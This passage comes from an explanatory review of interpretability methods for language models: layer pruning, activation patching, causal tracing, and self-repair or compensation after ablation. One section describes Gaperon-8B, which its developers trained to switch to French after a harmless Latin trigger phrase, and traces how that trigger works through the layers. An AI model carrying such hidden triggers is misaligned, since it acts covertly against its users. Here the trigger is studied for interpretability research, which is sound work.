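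Cosine similarity can also depend heavily on a few coordinates of the stream. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion. Stretches of more than 15 of the model's early layers look almost identical, and much of this similarity comes from one outlying value. The early layers withstood heavier pruning than later ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

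The last layer is another exception to the rule that deep layers are dispensable. When Men and colleagues removed it from Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37, which gives N = 0.56. Removing only its attention raised perplexity to 7.65, and removing only its MLP raised it to 12.35. They suggest that this final MLP works as part of the classifier that turns the stream into scores for tokens.

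### The same questions scored in different ways

MMLU results usually come from likelihood scoring, in which the model generates no text and the listed option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the scoring method matters by removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scoring MMLU in three ways. The first used the likelihoods of the answer options, the second used the likelihood of a continuation of the text, and the third had the model generate its answer.

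Under both kinds of likelihood scoring, only the earliest layers looked necessary. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle or deep layers also caused substantial drops. The models and benchmark were the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers asked for and scored the answers. This weakens the earlier suggestion, based on good multiple-choice scores after pruning, that the deeper layers contributed little.

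Part of the explanation may be that the right option only has to score higher than a few listed alternatives, while a generated answer has to score higher than everything else the model could write. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in Qwen3-8B after deleting half of its individual weights, rather than whole layers. They took questions the full model had answered correctly in both formats. For 39% of these in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could no longer generate the answer but still picked it from a list.

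In such cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of a vocabulary of 151,936. That small drop from first place is enough to make the generated answer wrong if the model always outputs its most probable token. If removing a layer works the same way, a layer that looks dispensable on a multiple-choice test may provide the small increase in probability that ranks the right answer first.

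Some of the loss Wen and colleagues measured may come from strict marking. In their main illustration, the full model dates the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427", and they mark the pruned model's answer, "the 15th century", as wrong.

Men and colleagues had suspected that small errors build up as a model writes a long answer. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) avoided any such build-up by scoring only the first token of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing a single layer near the middle still substantially reduced accuracy, so the damage isn't just a side effect of long answers.

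An experiment by Gromov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their pruned Llama-2-70B held up well on MMLU even when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell with any amount of pruning. They concluded that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for generating many tokens. This partly conflicts with Song and colleagues' finding that deep layers are necessary for generated MMLU answers, though Song and colleagues used much smaller models. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Gromov and colleagues found that any pruning hurt performance, whereas Song and colleagues found that only early layers mattered in Llama-3.1-8B.

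### Retrieval, arithmetic and single attention heads

Song and colleagues also compared tasks. In key-value retrieval, the model has to find the value for a given key. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while removing any later layer left it nearly perfect. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B depended on particular layers spread through the network, especially layers 6, 23 and 35. Accuracy fell by more than 0.5 in the worst cases.

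Song and colleagues conclude from such results that retrieval is concentrated in shallow layers while reasoning relies on deep ones. But they scored retrieval by likelihood and GSM8K by generated answers, and their own MMLU experiment shows that likelihood scoring hides the role of deeper layers. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the task from that of the scoring. The pattern also depends on the model, since GSM8K accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B was most sensitive to early and middle layers.

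A critical layer's effect can come from a small part of the layer. The attention part of a transformer layer consists of several heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. When Song and colleagues removed the 32 heads of layer 35 in Qwen3-8B one at a time, a few of the removals lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 0.6 and most made little or no difference. They didn't find such concentration in the three layers they tested in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, where removing any single head lowered accuracy by at most about 0.03.

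Song and colleagues call the critical heads in layer 35 "reasoning heads", which goes further than the experiment supports. Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3-8B, so no later layer can build on what its heads contribute. They can only change which token the model writes next. Removing one might lower accuracy by spoiling a calculation, by making the model stop too early, or by making it write its answer in a form the scorer doesn't recognise, and the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened.

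Some heads do very little on a typical input. Many heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, known as an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing any one head that attends strongly to this marker left MMLU accuracy close to normal in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Removing other heads had more varied effects and occasionally lowered accuracy. The drops were largest in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads, while the other two models each have more than 1,000.

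### Removing a layer for only part of the computation

A language model first reads the prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. While writing, it can attend to what its layers computed at each position of the prompt. A layer can therefore affect the answer by processing the prompt or by helping to produce each new token. To separate these roles, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* compares skipping a layer throughout with removing only part of its effect. When the researchers skip a layer only while the model reads the prompt, the layer still processes every new token, so any effect on the answer must come from the layer's processing of the prompt. When they subtract the layer's contribution from the input of one later layer, they recompute only that later layer. In another version, they make this subtraction only at the positions of generated tokens.

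The researchers score each intervention by how much it changes a later layer's contribution, relative to the usual size of that contribution. In Qwen3-8B, intervening on layers in the middle of the network tended to cause the largest changes, whereas rankings by loss usually put early layers first. The two rankings can differ because a later layer's contribution may change a lot without changing the answer.

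Skipping a layer only at earlier positions can also show whether it helps with predictions at those positions or at later ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports such a test on Llama 3.1 70B, using GSM8K. Skipping layers in the second half of the network changed predictions at the positions where they were skipped but hardly affected predictions for future tokens. These layers seem to refine each prediction largely independently of the others.

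*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same idea to protein language models, which treat amino acids as tokens. Skipping early layers usually changed later computations more than skipping late ones. But in models that don't generate proteins from one end to the other, skipping some early layers also had little effect on the final output.

### The first layer

If removing a layer breaks a decision, that does not necessarily mean the layer makes the decision. This inference is hardest to defend for the first layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an experiment that deleted a transformer's layers one at a time. Only the first was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. Shrestha and colleagues mostly left the first layer out of their single-layer tests because removing it gave such poor results.

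Lad and colleagues suggest that this is because the first stage of a language model combines each token with its neighbours to represent words in context, which almost any task needs. If skipping the first layer stopped a chatbot from refusing a dangerous request, it would probably also stop the chatbot from naming the capital of France, so we would learn very little about refusal.

Without the first layer, every later layer receives input unlike anything it encountered in training, which is the mismatch Gromov and colleagues describe. Some of the damage comes from how those layers respond to that input. A large total effect therefore doesn't show whether a layer contributes directly to the output, prepares input for other layers, or is followed by layers that fail badly without it. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, which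 suggests that preparation accounts for much of the total effect.

A more informative test is whether removing a layer damages one task and spares others. In the three models Shrestha and colleagues tested, removing certain single layers caused sharp drops in maths and coding performance while summarisation stayed largely stable. Removing layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in its code. These layers are better candidates for a specific role than a first layer whose removal ruins performance on every task.

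Even a selective effect needs checking against the model's outputs. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the model's text became much more repetitive, but its task scores didn't drop. They read the outputs and found that the model gave a valid answer and then rambled. A scorer that took the last number in the output as the answer could have marked many of these responses wrong and made layer 24 look necessary for arithmetic.

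### Skipping blocks in the three-block example

The table gives the results of skipping each block when s = +1. The results for the correct answer are the same when s = −1. The last column gives Block Influence, which needs no intervention.

| Block skipped | D | Fall in D | N | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

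Block 1 ranks far ahead by necessity, but block 2 ranks first by Block Influence. Block 2 changes the stream's direction more because it adds 2 to one coordinate, while block 1 adds only 1. But block 3 makes up most of the difference when block 2 is missing, whereas nothing can replace block 1. Re-initialising the blocks gives the same ranking as necessity and similar drops in D, because a re-initialised block adds almost nothing.

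Block 1 also reproduces the first-layer problem. It only copies the input to a place where the other blocks can read it. If the network also used u for another decision, skipping block 1 would destroy that decision too.

Here, replacing a block's contribution with its mean has the same effect as skipping the block, because its contributions on the two inputs average to zero. Resampling from the two inputs lowers D by the same amount on average, but individual draws differ. Skipping block 1 reduces D from 2 to 0, which leaves the network undecided. Resampling it leaves D at 2 in half the draws and changes it to −2 in the other half, which makes the network confidently wrong.

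Another intervention removes block 1's contribution from the input of just one later block, then runs the rest of the network. If block 2 doesn't receive it, D falls to 1.5. If block 3 doesn't receive it, block 3 adds 1.5(0 − 2/2) = −1.5 and D falls to 0.5. Block 3 therefore depends heavily on block 1, although skipping block 3 doesn't lower D. The effects of skipping single blocks also can't be added to get the effect of skipping several. Skipping blocks 2 and 3 together lowers D by 2, and dividing such joint effects fairly between layers takes a separate method, such as Shapley values.

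## Swapping a layer's activations between two inputs

Skipping a layer removes everything it contributes, including parts the network needs to process almost any input. Activation patching is more selective because it copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Anything the layer computes identically for both inputs stays in place, so any change in the output comes only from the differences between the two activations.

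### Three runs and a ratio

The usual procedure takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network processes an input it handles correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a version with the key information changed or destroyed, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted input again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved clean value and lets everything after it run as usual.

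If the network answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the patched activation carried something the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for each layer gives a ranking. The usual score is the share of the lost margin that the patch restores:

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

M is the decision metric, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If M is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, recovery is 50%. Recovery is negative if the patch pushes the decision further from the clean answer, and it can exceed 100%.

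Dividing by the gap makes results comparable across prompts and models, but the ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. If corruption lowers the margin only from 2.0 to 1.9, a patch that raises it by 0.1 scores 100%. A few such pairs can dominate an average, so it makes sense to discard them.

### Patching the three-block example

Let s = +1 be the clean input and s = −1 the corrupted one, so D is 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Patching block 1's clean output into the corrupted run makes the block add 1 to u instead of −1. The later blocks then behave as in the clean run, and D = 2. Patching block 2's output instead makes that block add 2 to d, but u is still −1, so block 3 adds 1.5(−1 − 2/2) = −3 and D = −1. Block 3's output is 0 in both runs, so patching it leaves D at −2.

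| Block | D, block's output patched | Recovery | D, whole state patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | −2 | 0% | 2 | 100% |

Patching the blocks' outputs gives the same ranking as skipping them. The two methods would rank a block differently if it added the same large number on both inputs, because its patching score would always be zero.

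The last two columns show the result of copying the whole residual stream after a block, rather than only what that block added. The later blocks receive only those three numbers, so the rest of the patched run is identical to the clean run and recovery is 100% at every depth. Recovery after block 3 would be 100% even if that block did nothing, so whole-state patching can't rank layers when there is only one position.

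When the input has several token positions, the experimenter can restore the state at one position and leave the others corrupted. Suppose x is at the first position, u and d are at the second, and block 1 is an attention step that carries x to the second. Restoring the second position recovers 0% before block 1 and 100% after it. Restoring the first position recovers 100% before block 1 and 0% after it. The change across block 1 shows where the information moves. But recovery at the second position stays at 100% from then on, so the method still doesn't distinguish block 2 from block 3.

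In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a harmless nine-token Latin phrase. Restoring the stream at all nine positions recovered about 100% of the switch from layer 0 onwards. With only the last position restored, recovery rose gradually over layers 3 to 7, as attention heads gathered information about the phrase at that position.

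Patching individual outputs gave different results. Patching the last layer's MLP recovered 62%, while patching any single head in layers 3 to 6 recovered no more than about 3%. So the early layers bring the signal to the last position, and the last MLP turns it into French. A single ranking would not show both steps.

### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates direct from indirect effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) brought the method to language models by treating individual attention heads and neurons as mediators, the intermediate steps between the prompt and the output.

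In a study of gender bias, researchers gave a language model the prompt "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one component, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the component the value it takes when the prompt says "man". This is an activation patch, and the resulting change in the ratio is the component's indirect effect.

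In GPT-2 small, the heads with the largest indirect effects were in the middle layers. Patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six the selection procedure chose were in layers 4 and 5. Ten heads may have been enough partly because many of the others reduced the total effect. For neurons, which the researchers tested on other prompts, the word embeddings and the first layer had the strongest effects. The ranking of layers therefore depended on which components they patched.

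In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version of the method, called causal tracing, to study where a model recalls facts. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly from prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They then restored the clean run's activations at one layer and one token position at a time.

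Restoring the last position in the last layers had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from that position. The new finding was a second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise. Restoring only the MLP outputs at this site had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

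Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLPs more directly, by restoring the stream at the last subject token while holding the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring it at higher layers worked almost as well as before. They concluded that the MLPs in between were needed to turn the subject's name into facts about it, which attention later copied to the end of the prompt.

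Sometimes a subject token before the last was decisive, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". Larger models showed a similar pattern, but with the peak at different layers. Meng and colleagues later rewrote facts in these MLPs, but whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit is a separate question.

### Restoring and corrupting can disagree

Causal tracing restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. An experimenter can also do the reverse and insert a corrupted activation into a clean run. The score is then the share of the margin that the patch destroys:

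damage = (M_clean − M_patched) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

Many papers call restoring "denoising" and corrupting "noising", even when the corrupted run involves no random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the decision back, while corrupting tests whether it is necessary to maintain the decision. Both conclusions depend on the state of the rest of the network, which is corrupted in the first test and clean in the second.

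In the three-block example, both directions give 100%, 25% and 0%. To show why the two directions can differ, Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that combines the outputs of A and B. The last row of the table adds a third case, in which C sums the two outputs with equal weight.

| What C requires | Recovery from restoring A alone | Damage from corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B (AND) | 0% | 100% |
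| Either A or B (OR) | 100% | 0% |
| The sum of A and B | 50% | 50% |

Restoring one component at a time misses components that work only together. If C needs both A and B, restoring A does not change C because B is still corrupted. Corrupting one component at a time misses redundant components, because if either input is enough (an OR gate), C still works with A corrupted and B clean. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which extends this analysis, points out that most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour rely on corrupting, so they cannot fully recover OR gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

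Gaperon-8B is a real example of the AND pattern. At layer 3, the state at the last position was necessary for the switch to French but far from sufficient. Corrupting the stream there at any layer eliminated the switch, but restoring it at layer 3 recovered only 1% of the switch in the main experiments, because later heads still had to collect information from the other positions, which were corrupted.

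Restoring also tends to favour late components, because a late layer's clean output already contains the results of the earlier layers' computation in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the pair. Restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer even though the head is still corrupted, but restoring only the head's output does not. Corrupting either one breaks the answer. Similarly, the 62% recovery from Gaperon's last MLP doesn't mean that this MLP detected the Latin phrase.

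### Noise or a second prompt

The height and position of the peak can depend on how the experimenter corrupts the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the fact-tracing experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. When they corrupted the subject with noise, restoring MLPs at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak was barely noticeable. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

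They suspect that noise breaks parts of the network because it produces inputs unlike any in training. Their evidence comes from a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three heads in this circuit copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts, they direct 58% of their attention to that name on average. With noise, they split it almost evenly between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the full margin when the corrupted input was another valid sentence, but only 49% of it when the corruption was noise.

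On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, Zhang and Nanda found a sharper peak with replacement prompts than with noise. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues compared noise with random common English words. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% with noise and 47% with words, but at layers 7, 15 and 31 the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. The choice of method mattered most in the early layers, probably because attention heads in later layers still take input from the corrupted positions.

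The choice of replacement prompt also determines which processing the experiment locates. Heimersheim and Nanda give three alternatives to "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the processing of the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates the processing of its language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the processing that determines which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. A layer could rank first in one of these experiments and last in another.

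### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues scored their patches by probability. Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs at every position and compared the total effect at the last subject token with the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. The table gives the ratio of these two totals.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
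| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise is used to corrupt the input, the last subject token is the more important site as measured by probability but the less important one as measured by logit difference. This dependence on the metric weakens the original conclusion that the last subject token is special.

Measuring effects by probability also tends to miss components that reduce the model's support for the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the right answer's probability to 3%, restoring such a component can lower it by at most three percentage points, so the effect looks negligible. The logit difference has no such limit, so Zhang and Nanda recommend it over probability.

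In the three-block example, patching block 2 recovers 25% of the margin but only 20% of the lost probability. Both measures rank the blocks in the same order, as sometimes happens in large models. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.1-8B that compared the change in the model's whole output distribution with the similarity of an internal vector to a reference. The two metrics picked out nearly the same heads and neurons, though the test covered only one task.

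### One layer or a window

Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so they restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time and plotted each result near the middle of its window. The 6.6-point peak for MLPs comes from the window centred on layer 17.

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of layers together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the corresponding sums. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak at layer 15. They suggest that restoring a window can stop corrupted information from entering through the layers inside it, and that several layers may together produce an effect that none produces alone.

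The three-block example shows the first of these mechanisms. Restoring block 2 recovers 25% and restoring block 3 recovers nothing, but restoring both recovers 100%. When only block 2 is restored, the mismatch between the clean d and the corrupted u changes block 3's output, which cancels most of the improvement. Restoring block 3's output as well prevents this cancellation. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the 100% recovery to either block alone.

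Windows of several layers don't always produce larger effects than single layers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examines models whose beliefs had shifted after further training on false information. Restoring three neighbouring layers did not consistently recover the correct belief better than restoring the best single layer. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

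Even patching a single layer's clean output into a corrupted run can create a mismatch. In Gaperon-8B, restoring the output of any one MLP in layers 5 to 30 moved the model away from French, with recoveries of −5% to −20%. Yet the residual stream carried the signal for French at those depths, since corrupting the stream removed it. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative scores to clean outputs that don't fit their corrupted surroundings, rather than to MLPs that suppress French.

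### Tracing facts in other architectures

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether the mid-layer site exists in masked diffusion models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several steps instead of generating text from left to right. Tokens in these models can attend in both directions, so the models might not collect facts at the end of the subject's name.

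Park and Jo traced two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two left-to-right models of similar size. All four had an early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts on which each pair of models was equally confident. Park and Jo used noise corruption, a probability metric and windows of layers, the settings that strengthened the original result in Zhang and Nanda's tests. These settings make the height of the peaks hard to interpret, but they don't explain the difference between the models. Park and Jo also found the same region when they disabled the MLPs.

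In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Restoring the layer's output doesn't show which experts were responsible. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) therefore restored whole layers first and then single experts. They used 128 facts to choose the layer and the expert, and another 128 to test that choice.

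In Qwen3-30B, which uses eight of 128 experts per layer for each token, restoring layer 44 raised the margin by 0.90 on the test facts, and one expert accounted for 51.4% of the increase. In Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts, restoring layer 19 raised the margin by 0.46, but the selected expert helped less than other active experts in the same layer. The pair of experts the router chose did better on average than other pairs. So the effect in Mixtral came from a combination of experts, and attributing it to one of them would have been misleading.

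Lu and colleagues patched only the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Their experiment could not have detected a mid-layer site at the subject, so their high score for layer 44 of 48 doesn't conflict with one. The broader idea that a fact has one site remains disputed. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026) takes the opposite position.

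### Preferences and injected concepts

Researchers have also used patching to study decisions that don't involve recalling a fact. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct chooses between a sooner reward and a later one by patching between 71 pairs of prompts with different time horizons. The attention parts of layers 24 and 21 and the MLPs of layers 35 and 31 had clearly larger average effects than the other components. A separate gradient-based estimate also put most of the effect in layer 24 and layers 31 to 35.

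This agreement makes the result more credible, but it covers only one model and one financial task. When the model classified time horizons instead, using 160 pairs of prompts, attention in layer 24 was again important, but so were MLPs in layers 8 to 11. Some of the components were therefore specific to the task. Layer 35 is also the model's last layer, so its MLP may be outputting a choice that earlier layers had largely determined.

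The two runs can use the same prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma3-27B, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The instruction-tuned model said yes in 39.0% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one.

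The later layers were patched in both directions. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any MLP. It was also the only component that significantly raised detection when its output was copied from an injected run into one without an injection. Both results indicate that this MLP matters, but detection can't depend on it alone, since more than half of the detections remained without its normal output.

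The base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, showed no such peak at layer 45. This fits the researchers' view that the mechanism develops during later training, but it is weak evidence by itself because the base model had no reliable detection to trace to a layer. Its answers reported a detected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. Features in the layer-45 MLP that promote the answer "No" provide better evidence. Injected concepts suppressed these features strongly in the instruction-tuned model but much less in the base model.

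### Withdrawing a visual cue

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) applied patching to image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, tends to show water birds against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can learn to use the background. For each image, they made a matching version without the cue and ran the classifier on both. At each depth, they replaced the original run's activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run. They scored each depth by the share of the cue's effect on the predicted class's logit that the replacement removed.

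This is the corrupting direction, restricted to some positions. In early layers, the replacement removed most of the cue's effect. In later layers it stopped working. In 86.2% to 93.1% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, the score fell below a threshold and stayed there for several layers, which Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in. The median onset was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

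A low score means that replacing the activations at the cue's original location is no longer enough to remove its effect. Other positions probably hold the information by then, and in most cases the differences caused by the cue had begun to spread before the score collapsed. The onset of lock-in is therefore not the depth at which the classifier makes its decision. Replacing the activations at every position would remove the cue's whole effect at any depth, for the same reason that whole-state patching always recovers 100% in the three-block example.

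Lock-in is still useful because it indicates how late a local correction can work. In 83.4% to 91.0% of cases, the best layer for correcting the cue came before the onset of lock-in. But the onset varied between images. In one network, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of cars, it fell between 57% and 75% of the network's depth for the middle half of cases, so a layer chosen from the average onset would be too late for many images.

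## When other layers compensate for the one removed

Suppose two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, and either stone would have broken it. The window still breaks if you take away only one throw, so a test that removes one cause at a time would find that neither throw mattered. Philosophers call this case overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, the second person throws only if the first misses. The first throw breaks the window, but the window would have broken without it.

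Ablating one layer at a time has the same weakness. If skipping a layer leaves a decision unchanged, it is tempting to conclude that the layer played no role in it. For a residual network, that argument needs three premises:

1. Skipping the layer leaves the margin unchanged.
2. The margin is the sum of what the layers contribute to it.
3. While the layer is missing, every other layer contributes the same as before.

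Suppose removing a layer leaves the network's output unchanged. This shows that the layer contributed nothing only if the output is the sum of the layers' contributions and the removal doesn't change what the other layers contribute. The first condition is nearly true in a residual network, apart from a rescaling step at the end. The second fails because later layers read the residual stream, so removing an earlier layer's contribution changes their input and usually their output.

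In the three-block example, block 3 compensates for 75% of block 2's contribution when block 2 is missing. If block 3's coefficient were 2 instead of 1.5, it would compensate for all of it. Skipping either block would then leave D at 2, and skipping both would reduce it to 0. This is preemption, because of the two, only block 2 contributes to D in the intact network.

One way to recover block 2's role is to skip it while holding block 3 at its ordinary output of 0. D then falls from 2 to 0, and this drop is block 2's direct effect. Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality uses a similar idea. Roughly, something can count as a cause if the outcome depends on it when we hold certain other facts as they actually were. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this theory might help decide which component is responsible for an output, the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that would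 replace it.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues observed this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They replaced the output of one layer's attention part with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's original top token. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 add much more than before, while the contributions of the other attention parts barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace a severed one.

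In ordinary runs, many late MLPs lower the logit of the token the model favours, and they compensated for an ablation by lowering it less. Together with the response from attention, this restored about 70% of the lost logit when a middle layer was ablated. Attention did more of the restoring when the ablated layer was early, and the MLPs did nearly all of it when it was layer 23 of 32.

Compensation on this scale can change how layers rank. If later layers restore 70% of what was lost, removing a layer that adds 3 to the logit lowers the logit by only 0.9, so that layer ranks below an uncompensated layer that adds 1. Removing the layers that contribute most may also trigger the most compensation.

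It is unclear why a model would have this ability, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. This model has it even though its developers didn't use dropout, a training method that switches off random units and that had earlier been suggested as the cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can compensate.

### Self-repair of single attention heads

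Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and one might expect less compensation for a smaller one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead, and used ordinary training text rather than prompts about facts. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

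If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In several models, the rest of the network compensated when many of the heads in later layers were ablated, but this self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect on a token's logit barely predicted how much ablating the head would change that logit. Sometimes the rest of the network overcorrected, and the prediction improved without the head.

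Part of the repair came from layer normalisation rather than from another head or MLP. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Contributions therefore don't simply add up. On the tokens where a head had its largest direct effects, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

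They also traced some of the MLPs' response to small groups of neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible differed between prompts.

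Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. They also speculated that the residual stream holds a provisional answer, which each layer improves. If one head doesn't perform its function, the stream still contains the signal that the function is needed, and that signal can activate a later head. Consistent with this idea, some heads that appear to be pure backups on one task perform the same function on ordinary text even when no other head has been removed. Other heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have replacements.

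Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of repair contributes. They used sentences in which the model must supply the right one of two names, and removed the heads that retrieve it. Their accounting is exact apart from a tiny residue:

fall in margin = direct contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − effect of rescaling

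Some heads suppress the name the model is about to give by lowering its logit. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the network recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, the remaining heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and rescaling accounted for the rest.

Recovery varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits from each of six Pythia models, which share their training data. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12. It had much less suppression to release (0.2 logits, against 1.1 in the smallest model), and its other attention heads responded less.

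Ablation scores therefore can't be compared across model sizes without checking for repair, because removing components with very different contributions can lower the margin by the same amount. Compensation can also occur when a contribution is only partly lost. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest model, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution but the margin fell by only 0.54.

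### Compensation before anything is removed

An ablation experiment compares only two states, intact and ablated, so a component that switches on only when another is ablated could look the same as one that always responds in proportion to its input. The terms "self-repair" and "backup" suggest the first kind, and McGrath and colleagues' simplest model of self-repair works this way.

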